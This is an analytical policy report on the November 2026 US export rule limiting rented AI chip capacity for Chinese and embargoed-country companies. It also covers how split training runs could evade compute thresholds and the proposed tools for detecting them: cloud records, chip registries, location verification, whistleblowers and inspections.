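The replacement is an interim final rule, which takes effect while the government is still collecting comments. Its central provision, 15 CFR 744.24, has been in force since 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP (the sum of the chips' ratings) to certain companies.

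The companies in question, or their ultimate parent companies, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The data centre itself can be in an allied country.

The limit applies to the capacity that covered companies rent, not to the data centre's total capacity. A data centre with 100,000 H100s stays below the limit if it rents only 700 of them to Chinese companies, while one with 800 H100s exceeds it if Chinese companies rent them all. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total as the access that the covered companies receive, which suggests that BIS adds together the access of all the covered customers at a data centre. If so, three unrelated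 Chinese companies renting 300 H100s each from the same data centre would together exceed the limit.

Exceeding the limit requires a licence but is not banned. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply.

The separate licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries applies whatever the buyer intends to do with the chips. The exemption for American-owned companies applies only if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless BIS has approved the parties in advance. None of these requirements depends on the 12 million TPP limit, so a Malaysian company may need a licence for a small cluster that only local customers will use.

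### The limit in chips and in FLOP

Dividing the limit of 12 million by the H100's rating of 15,840 gives 757.6, so a data centre can provide up to 757 H100s to covered companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) makes the same conversion for other hardware and uses a slightly lower rating for the H100.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
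|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, 757 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That is almost five times the compute used for Covenant-72B and about a third of that used for Apertus. In a year the same chips perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold of 10^25. A developer who used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would pass that threshold in a little over six months, although the chips' TPP rating would be the same.

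The largest known rentals are far above the limit. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would have about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the limit. The 300 Nvidia servers that Asia Times described would have about three times the limit if each held eight H100s.

A limit on capacity does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. None of the law firms mentions a minimum rental period. If there is none, renting 1,000 H100s for a day would exceed the limit, though the chips could perform only about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP in that time. A customer with 700 H100s would stay below the limit and could perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in three years. The limit also applies to chips used only to answer users' questions and never to train a model.

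### Linked data centres

The capacity can be at one data centre or spread across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. National Law Review quotes BIS as including "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure". As the law firms describe it, the definition sets no minimum network speed, unlike the 2023 cluster rule, so an ordinary internet connection might be enough.

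If an operator rents 400 H100s to the same Chinese company at each of two linked sites, the total of 800 puts the operator over the limit. If each data centre were counted separately, neither would come close. The linked-site definition therefore covers the simplest way of splitting capacity to avoid the limit.

It may also cover arrangements that don't involve joint training. Large cloud companies routinely move work and copy data between their sites. If all those sites count as linked, a company that rents 50 H100s to Chinese customers at each of 20 sites is over the limit, even if no customer uses more than one site. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might add their sites' capacity together, and whether to keep the machines for covered customers separate from the rest.

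The definition is harder to apply when the customer, rather than the operator, connects the sites. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of three independent operators. With DiLoCo, it could train one model on all 2,100 chips and perform about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, nearly as much as Apertus needed. The three groups of chips would share a workload and exchange copies of the model, which fits much of the definition. But the data centres as a whole would still be separate businesses, and an operator might not know about the other two. The definition could therefore be read as treating the three sites as one or as separate.

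A training run over the internet would require an even broader reading of the definition. As calculated earlier, about 350 participants with eight B200s each could perform 10^25 FLOP in three months. Each participant would have 288,000 TPP, about 2% of the limit, while the whole network would have about 101 million, more than eight times the limit. If a Chinese company organised the run, BIS would have to treat hundreds of contributors as linked data centres to apply the rule.

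Splitting a run among unlinked data centres also makes training less efficient. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the efficiency lost in DiLoCo, matching the quality of a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP at one site would take seven data centres with 757 H100s each. Matching a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than 100, though that figure is extrapolated well beyond the experiments. Evading the limit this way is therefore plausible for a model around the European threshold but much less so for one at 10^26 FLOP.

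### Changes of use and customer checks

A data centre can come under the rule long after it has received its chips. If an operator begins renting more than the limit to covered companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence even if the chips do not move. WilmerHale notes that the duty to obtain a licence falls on whoever possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. American-owned operators abroad are not exempt. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient that such a change of use will require one.

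To show that it had no knowledge of a prohibited use, the supplier must also obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether people or companies from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

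A Chinese company doesn't necessarily avoid the limit by having a non-Chinese company rent the chips. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that the word "for" covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them or provides models to it. A Singapore contractor that rented 1,000 H100s to train a model for a company in Shanghai would therefore count as if the Shanghai company were the customer. A contractor that did a fifth of the work in a pooled run would count too, because taking part in the training is enough.

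### Recommendation systems and the 90-day period

BIS exempts capacity that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services or content. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale notes that systems generating new content do not qualify.

The exemption could matter a lot to a company like ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations. But both the system and the capacity must serve only recommendations. The same H100 can rank videos and train a language model, and a cluster that switched between the two jobs would not qualify.

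Data centres that already provided "significant" capacity to covered companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then may not be enough, since the law firms describe a duty to obtain the licence. Operators that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster.

WilmerHale finds this part of the rule unclear. BIS doesn't define "significant", although the word seems to refer to the 12 million TPP limit, and it doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. An operator whose chips arrived lawfully and whose customers haven't changed could reasonably be unsure what it now needs a licence to do.

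### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports of goods, software and technology. According to WilmerHale, BIS had earlier advised that providing computational capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the cloud provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. Any licence BIS now requires for providing capacity is a large exception to that advice.

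BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to access through cloud services. Congress described the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority but didn't pass it. WilmerHale takes BIS's support as a sign that the bureau thought the law needed to change. But an agency can support a bill merely to remove doubt about powers it already claims, so BIS's support isn't conclusive.

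BIS has a better case for chips that a supplier has not yet shipped. Sending a chip to Malaysia is an export, and BIS already bases some licence requirements on who will use the goods. The case is weaker when the chips are already in Malaysia and only the customer's nationality changes. It is weakest for the 90-day requirement, which can apply to an operator that has neither moved its chips nor changed their use.

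BIS claims that its older 2023 control already covered many rentals, based on the words "for an entity". BIS considers a chip to be "for" a Chinese company if the company bought it directly or indirectly, or if the company is the exclusive or main remote user of the data centre. "Main" means using more than half of the total compute.

On this reading of the older control, it and the new rule cover different data centres. The examples assume that one Chinese company rents the H100s listed in the second column.

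| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese company | Share | Above the new limit? | Covered by the older control, as BIS reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 800 | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 | 800 | 40% | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 700 | 7% | No | No |

On this reading, the older control therefore has no minimum size and could cover a data centre with a dozen chips. Companies that shipped chips to such data centres after 2023 may have broken the law without realising it, and BIS says violators should disclose this voluntarily.

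The text of the control gives some support to both sides. "For an entity" could mean more than "to an entity", as BIS argues. But the example in the regulation is a Chinese cloud company located abroad, which would receive the chips itself. Although the example doesn't exclude other cases, a reader in 2023 would have had little reason to think of a foreign cloud company with Chinese customers.

BIS could have explained its wider reading in May 2026, when exporters asked whether the 2023 control still applied. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that the control did apply and that it covered companies outside China with a Chinese parent, but didn't mention renting. The guidance also said that bona fide data centre operators who otherwise complied with the regulations could keep using their chips until further notice.

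Lawyers outside the government are sceptical. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban announced in 2026 had existed since 2023. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney says the earlier rules arguably did not prevent remote access.

If a court rejected BIS's reading of the older control, the new limit of 12 million TPP could still stand. A ruling that BIS can't regulate a change of customer at all would weaken the controls more. Under that ruling, suppliers would still need licences for new chips bound for such data centres, but operators could rent out the chips they already had.

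### BIS's reasons and the companies' objections

BIS (2026) gave evasion as its main reason for the rule. Cloud computing had let people in countries that can't buy American chips use them remotely, and the rule is meant to treat remote access more like a physical shipment. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS as calling the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule mainly targets companies in China and other listed countries that rent large amounts of capacity in third countries.

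The reasoning is sound for training, because a developer can train the same model on a rented H100 as on one it owns. But an operator can cut off a customer who rents, while a chip smuggled into China is hard to take back. A strict rule on rentals could also make smuggling more attractive. These are reasons to treat rented and owned chips differently, but not to leave rentals unregulated.

BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it.

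Companies and trade associations can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and law firms that advise them have already identified likely objections. WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low" and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, which was more than twice as high. The comparison is imperfect because the older limit applied to a recipient's purchases in one year. A recipient that used the whole exception three years in a row could have accumulated about 5,100 H100s, whereas the new limit stays at 757 no matter how many years pass.

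Holland & Knight says the burden of compliance falls on chip designers, exporters, cloud companies and data centre operators. Suppliers have to collect information about customers they have never dealt with, and they bear the risk if the data centre refuses to provide it. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold level and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects for comments.

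The limit is low if the aim is only to stop Chinese companies from training the largest models abroad. A cluster at the limit, 757 H100s, would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. But customers can rent from several operators, and a higher limit would let them reach the same total with fewer contracts. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a developer would need 43 unlinked data centres at the present limit but only five at ten times that limit, assuming that splitting the run did not reduce efficiency.

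### A treaty limit of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues propose a much lower limit that would apply to every owner. Under the treaty outlined in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), countries would register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed that threshold, which equals a TPP of about 253,000, or about 2% of the American limit on rented capacity.

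The table shows what an H100 cluster at each limit could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The last column gives the number of such clusters needed for 10^25 FLOP in that time, assuming that splitting the run across clusters doesn't reduce efficiency. The power figures use Sastry and colleagues' estimate of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, excluding cooling.

| Limit | H100s | Power | FLOP in 90 days | Clusters for 10^25 FLOP |
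|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 cluster rule | 101,000 | 126 MW | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1 |
| November 2026 rule | 757 | 0.9 MW | 2.3 × 10^24 | 5 |
| Treaty proposal | 16 | 20 kW | 4.9 × 10^22 | 203 |

A developer could perform 10^25 FLOP on one cluster below the 2023 limit, without splitting the run. Under the treaty limit, the developer would have to hide more than 200 clusters and keep them working together for three months. If Epoch AI's estimate of the efficiency loss held for that many sites, the developer would need more than 700 clusters to match the quality of a 10^25 FLOP run at one site.

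Memory would limit such a run too. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them. At 14 bytes per parameter, the figure used in the Frontier feasibility study, they could hold a model of about 91 billion parameters during training. To train a larger model, a developer would have to divide it between clusters, which requires more communication.

The drawback of a limit as low as 16 H100-equivalents is that it would affect many more owners than the 2023 rule, which concerned only a handful of companies. University departments, hospitals and small firms that own a few servers and have no plans to train a large model would have to register.

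## Who can establish the total when the work is split

A law can cover a training run even when only the developer knows how much compute it used. In the earlier example, a company divides 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP equally between Norway, Japan and the United States. The European threshold applies to the finished model, but the operator of each data centre has records of only 8 × 10^24 FLOP and cannot tell from those records alone that the total is above 10^25 FLOP.

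Authorities therefore depend mainly on the developer's own report. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on self-reported compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check those figures. A developer that gives the European Commission a false total risks a fine only if someone detects it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks for inspectors. The first is to confirm that a developer used its declared computing capacity as it claims, and the second is to rule out undeclared use in known data centres, hidden ones or large scattered collections of chips. Splitting a run mainly makes the second task harder, because a developer that declares a split run can supply the records from every site.

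### What each party can see

Several parties hold part of the evidence.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's size, the training data and all the sites | In an open internet run, exactly what contributors' machines did |
| Cloud company | The customer's account, chips, hours, power use and network traffic | The customer's code and data, and its use of other companies' machines |
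| Chip seller | The buyer, the number of chips and the delivery address | What the chips compute and, without tracking, where they go later |
| Grid operator | The electricity drawn at each connection | Which jobs are running and for whom |
| Regulator | What companies report and what the law lets it demand | A run that nobody reports |
| Employee | Their own work and sometimes the whole project | Often, the work at other sites |

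Cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing and fraud detection. If a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days, the bill shows 2.16 million chip-hours, which at 30–50% utilisation comes to between 2.3 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. But the bill doesn't show whether the customer trained one model, trained ten, or used the chips to answer questions from the public.

Electricity records are useful only for large sites, because smaller runs draw too little power to stand out. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, although BLOOM's 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP is well above the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. Infrared images can also reveal a data centre by its heat. Neither method can distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published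 study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

### Compute structuring

In the United States, banks must report cash deposits above $10,000. A customer who splits $36,000 into four deposits of $9,000 to avoid the report is "structuring". *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to compute structuring, which means dividing a computing job so that each part stays below a reporting limit. The parts can run one after another or, with low-communication training, at the same time.

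The purpose matters in both cases. A company that uses two data centres because neither has enough chips isn't structuring its work to stay under a threshold, so a split run alone is not evidence of evasion.

Splitting a training run to avoid a compute threshold can't reduce the total under the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53, which both count the whole run. But it could defeat a rule that made each cloud company report its customers' large jobs. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, provided for such reports on foreign customers of American companies.

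Rahman, in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), judges that large training runs are feasible on hardware below registration limits, but that their cost rises steeply with scale.

### Adding the parts together again

Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies use records they can keep without reading a customer's code or data to look for structuring. A program would compare each job's total operations, operations per second and connection speed between servers with set limits. It would label a job above all three limits as training and a job above one or two as potential training. Customers would also declare what their jobs were for.

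The size above which a single job is checked has to be far below the legal threshold, because each job may be only part of a run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest checking every job above about 10^24.

The program would then add up one customer's suspected jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total passed the legal threshold, the customer would face an inspection. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, four successive jobs of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would each be too small to report, but their total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed the threshold.

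A separate test is based on computing speed. Seferis and Fist assume that developers want to finish a leading model within about 18 months, because one that took three years or more would be out of date. The program would therefore flag any customer whose suspected jobs had enough combined speed to reach the threshold within three or four years. At 40% utilisation, about 2,700 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in three years, and about 270 could perform 10^25.

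The difference between those numbers affects how many innocent customers the program would flag. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect that only a few companies can afford the largest runs. That is reasonable for customers with 2,700 H100s, but with the European threshold the program would also flag many customers who had a few hundred chips and no plans to train a model anywhere near 10^25 FLOP.

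Seferis and Fist report no experiment, so they give no measured rate of detection or false alarms. Their conclusion that detection is "probably both feasible and practical" depends on assumptions about cloud companies and developers. One of their arguments is strong even without a test. A customer can add activity to disguise a job, but still has to run the operations needed for training.

The assumption that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a leading training run is more doubtful for lower thresholds. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,250 H100s, which many smaller companies could supply. The method also does not cover machines that developers own.

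Seferis and Fist concede that the method would fail if the parts of a run needed to exchange almost no data. They considered this unlikely for leading models, partly because the experiments they cite trained models of at most a billion parameters. Low-communication training has since worked for Covenant-72B, a model more than 70 times that size, though still far from the frontier.

The other difficulty is recognising training. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power and network traffic. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, and the software misclassifies 5% of the training jobs and 5% of the others. It would correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. A flag could therefore justify questioning the customer, but not penalising them. Nobody has systematically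 tested the software on customers who are trying to mislead it, and Seferis and Fist note that the available data doesn't represent the training of leading models.

### Customer identification

A cloud company can add up a customer's jobs only if it knows which accounts belong to that customer. Customer identification, which banks call "know your customer", means finding out who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the machines for. This could show that two apparently unrelated companies have the same owner.

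Cloud companies already hold names, billing addresses and payment details. Checking who ultimately owns a customer takes more work, and Ansari classes a full system for this as achievable in the near term rather than available now. The American export rule of November 2026 has made some of these ownership checks a practical necessity for foreign data centres, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. However, they are meant to identify owners from China and other listed countries, not large training runs.

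Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for linking customer identification to training compute. Each cloud company would count a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the customer reached a set fraction of the legal threshold. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come after about 3.5 million H100-hours. The company would not need to see the customer's data or code.

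Identification would still require the company to keep personal information about owners and senior staff. Privacy law could restrict the transfer of that information, particularly between the EU and the United States. Large cloud companies could afford this more easily than small ones. Strict checks could also drive some customers to countries where checks are weaker.

### Sharing records between cloud companies

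In the three-country example, even if each company identified its customers perfectly, the total would remain unknown unless the three companies shared their records. Kryś and colleagues consider structuring across companies difficult to detect without this sharing. They wrote in 2025 that work on customer identification and monitoring was progressing too slowly to address the risk.

Seferis and Fist say that reporting to other cloud companies or a central body is only partly in place. Most of the technical information already exists, so the main obstacle is political. The United States, the EU and China would have to agree on who receives the records, and part of a run could still go uncounted if it took place at a cloud company in a country outside the agreement.

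Cloud companies would also be handing over sensitive information. A competitor could infer from the size and timing of a customer's jobs that a new model was on the way. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers. But each customer would need the same identifier at every cloud company for its total to be added up, so some organisation would have to know which identifier belonged to whom. Its records would amount to a list of the world's largest AI projects, which thieves and spies would have good reason to want.

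### Chip registries

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, from manufacture to destruction. It would cover machines that developers own, which cloud records miss. It could set an upper limit on how much computation an owner's chips had done, though it couldn't show what they had computed. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, 500 H100s can perform about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, so a regulator could be fairly confident that their owner had not trained a 10^25 FLOP model alone in that time.

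A registry is practical because so few factories make the chips. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories that could make an advanced type of chip in 2023, and thinks a registry would need engineering work but no fundamental research. Governments can already check customs records for suspicious trade routes. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

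Owners would have to report each sale or move. This work and the risk of abuse would both grow with the number of chips in the registry. Sastry and colleagues warned that corrupt or oppressive governments could misuse a registry, for example to identify who had the means to develop AI independently.

### Location verification

A registry becomes unreliable if owners move chips without reporting it, a problem that location verification is meant to solve. In one method, a server at a known location sends a chip a new mathematical challenge, and the chip returns an answer that only it can produce. Because signals in optical fibre travel at a known speed, a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds can be at most about 400 km away by fibre. Delays in the network can make the chip appear farther away but not closer. Answers to several servers narrow down its position.

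Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough, and that setting up and maintaining the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method can show which country a chip is in but not what the chip is being used for, so it is more directly useful for enforcing export controls than for calculating training compute.

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. Reports differ on what it requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a congressional press release that describes location verification as mandatory. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 in March 2026 did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off.

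The committee's text supports ZDNet Korea's account. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a passage that allows several kinds of security mechanism, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law takes effect to require such a mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the text doesn't require the audits to be unannounced and that a year is too long.

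The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Bill Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

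Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence than Foster's recollection. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company announced a new rule at the end of November 2026. Its "neocloud" customers (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits.

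By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, Eastland writes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. She writes that companies could meet the act's requirement by tracking either location or inventory. Either would give the American government more information about foreign companies' equipment, which some governments may see as a threat to their sovereignty.

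### Whistleblowers

An employee may know something that no meter or invoice shows, such as that teams at three sites are working on the same model. To encourage employees to report violations, whistleblower programmes protect them from retaliation and sometimes pay them.

In May 2026, the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a person whose information led to a successful case could receive 10–30% of the fines collected. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not dismiss or harass staff for lawful reports. The bill still needed approval from the House of Representatives after the Senate vote, and it covers export violations rather than unreported training runs.

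*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends a whistleblower programme for training runs. It argues that a distributed operation needs more staff than a single secure facility, so more people could report it. Measures that force an evader to use more sites would increase that number further. Whistleblowing also needs no new hardware, so it could work with the chips already in use.

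If n people know about a violation and each has an independent probability p of reporting it, the probability of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person has an assumed 2% probability of disclosing the project, the probability that at least one does is 18% for 10 people and 87% for 100. In practice, their decisions aren't independent, because colleagues may share the same loyalties or fears. A technician who replaces faulty servers at one site may also not know that the site is part of a larger run. The calculation should therefore count only the people who understand the project, and their number may grow more slowly than the number of sites.

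Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but they think the effect is uncertain, for much the same reason. They suggest confidential reports on a narrow set of violations, which would expose fewer trade secrets and leave less room for abuse. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions. Better lie detection might make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it.

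### Inspections and checks on declared totals

Inspectors can count chips and examine records that outsiders cannot obtain. Ansari finds no technical obstacle to periodic inspections of data centres, and the EU has been able to inspect AI models since August 2026. But site inspections take a lot of staff time, and unless the operator has kept good records, they show only what is happening during the visit. If a run is split across three countries, inspectors would need access in all three.

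A developer's records could also help confirm the total it has declared. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records which data it used between them. An inspector repeats the training between two saved copies and checks whether the results match. Repeating 1% of a 10^25 FLOP run would take 10^23 FLOP, or about 32 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ansari describes a proposal to run the test on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, because the inspector would need access to the model and data. The method still needs research before regulators could rely on it.

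Other proposals involve measuring the machines during training. Baker and colleagues describe devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that use power and other physical measurements to estimate how much computing a data centre has done. An inspector could compare the estimate with the declared jobs and ask about any difference. Operators could add some of these devices to existing clusters, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of them.

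Chips could eventually count operations themselves. The H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying the count. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If companies had started in 2026, secure counters would have become common between about 2031 and 2034.

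All these methods could expose models, data and business plans. Baker and colleagues therefore limit the checks they propose to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A 90-day run on H100s at the European threshold would be covered, but a run such as Covenant-72B would not. Baker and colleagues also recommend tools that test a claim without revealing the underlying data, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

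### Whether compute can be governed at all

Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that AI is not a distinct object that governments can regulate. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) describes it as part of a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he argues that machine learning applications have existed since the rise of the internet and raised the same policy concerns then. He sees no clear line between governing AI and governing computing in general, so he considers many proposals either unworkable or dependent on "extraordinary centralizations of power".

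Kryś and colleagues don't respond to Mueller directly, but they argue against the practical part of his case. Low-communication training lets developers use chips in different places but doesn't reduce the number they need. The leading developers will still benefit from very large numbers of chips, and fast memory alone can account for nearly half the cost of the most advanced ones. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect controls on compute, including export controls, to remain relevant for the foreseeable future.

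Their reply is persuasive for large runs. Very few users of ordinary computers have the thousands of chips that a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs, so a threshold at that level doesn't require control of all computing, though Mueller's argument suggests it would. A regulator might still fail to find a particular run, but it would have a limited number of chip owners and cloud customers to examine.

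The reply is weaker for small runs. Many organisations could assemble enough chips for a run the size of Covenant-72B, so to catch such runs a government would have to monitor far more chip owners, many of whom do no large-scale AI training. A registry of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, as in the treaty proposal, would come much closer to the general control of computing that Mueller warns against. Kryś and colleagues also concede that a fully decentralised run, still hypothetical for large models, would leave the authorities with no obvious person or machine to act against.

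## Whether training compute still identifies the models that matter

A regulator who knew the exact training compute of every model could still supervise the wrong ones. Suppose a company secretly trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers that model, so the problem is enforcement. Now suppose another company openly trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that is as capable as its competitors' models at 3 × 10^25. The company has broken no rule, but the threshold misses its model, and better monitoring of training runs would not change that.

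Critics sometimes treat the two problems as one. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a post on the policy blog Hyperdimensional, argues both that developers could hide a large run by splitting it and that small models keep catching up with large ones. Only the first argument concerns linked data centres.

### The case for the proxy

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, connect compute to risk through a chain of loose correlations, from lower prediction error to greater capabilities to greater potential harm, so they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They still prefer it to the alternatives because developers can calculate it before training, outsiders can check it without seeing the code or data, and it is hard to manipulate. A developer can raise or lower a benchmark score without changing the model's abilities much, but using less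 compute with the same methods normally makes the model worse.

They think a crude measure should trigger only light or provisional duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The safeguards the developer needs should then depend on the test results. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. Regulators can use the number of users to choose which platforms to examine, even though it doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

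*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that misclassifying a model does little harm if the only duty is to register it. Some companies would do unnecessary paperwork, but the government would learn much more about the leading models. The argument is weaker for the European threshold because providers above it must also reduce risks and keep the model secure.

### The case against it

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She also thinks governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes much of the same case to policymakers. The two texts aren't independent, because Hooker led Cohere's research lab, and Cohere has an interest in the outcome because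 it develops language models.

Cohere points out that better data, fine-tuning and access to tools can improve a model without much more training compute. It also lists small models that outperform large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

These examples compare models by parameter count, which can be a poor guide to training compute. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Llama 3 8B at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than BLOOM used, although BLOOM has 22 times as many parameters. Llama 3 8B used more because Meta trained it on far more text. A small model can therefore come from a large training run, so these examples are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem.

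Epoch AI sometimes has to infer a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute is known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. DeepSeek-V2, for example, took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 4.6 × 10^24. Compute can therefore distinguish a typical 10^24 FLOP model from a typical 10^26 FLOP model of the same generation, but it can't reliably rank two models at 8 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP by capability. The test covered only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, so it provides little evidence about comparisons across several years.

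Some dangerous models need so little compute that no general threshold would catch them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that normally searches for compounds with low toxicity. When researchers reversed that goal, the program needed less than six hours to produce tens of thousands of potentially poisonous ones.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance after t months is

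C × 2^(−t/9)

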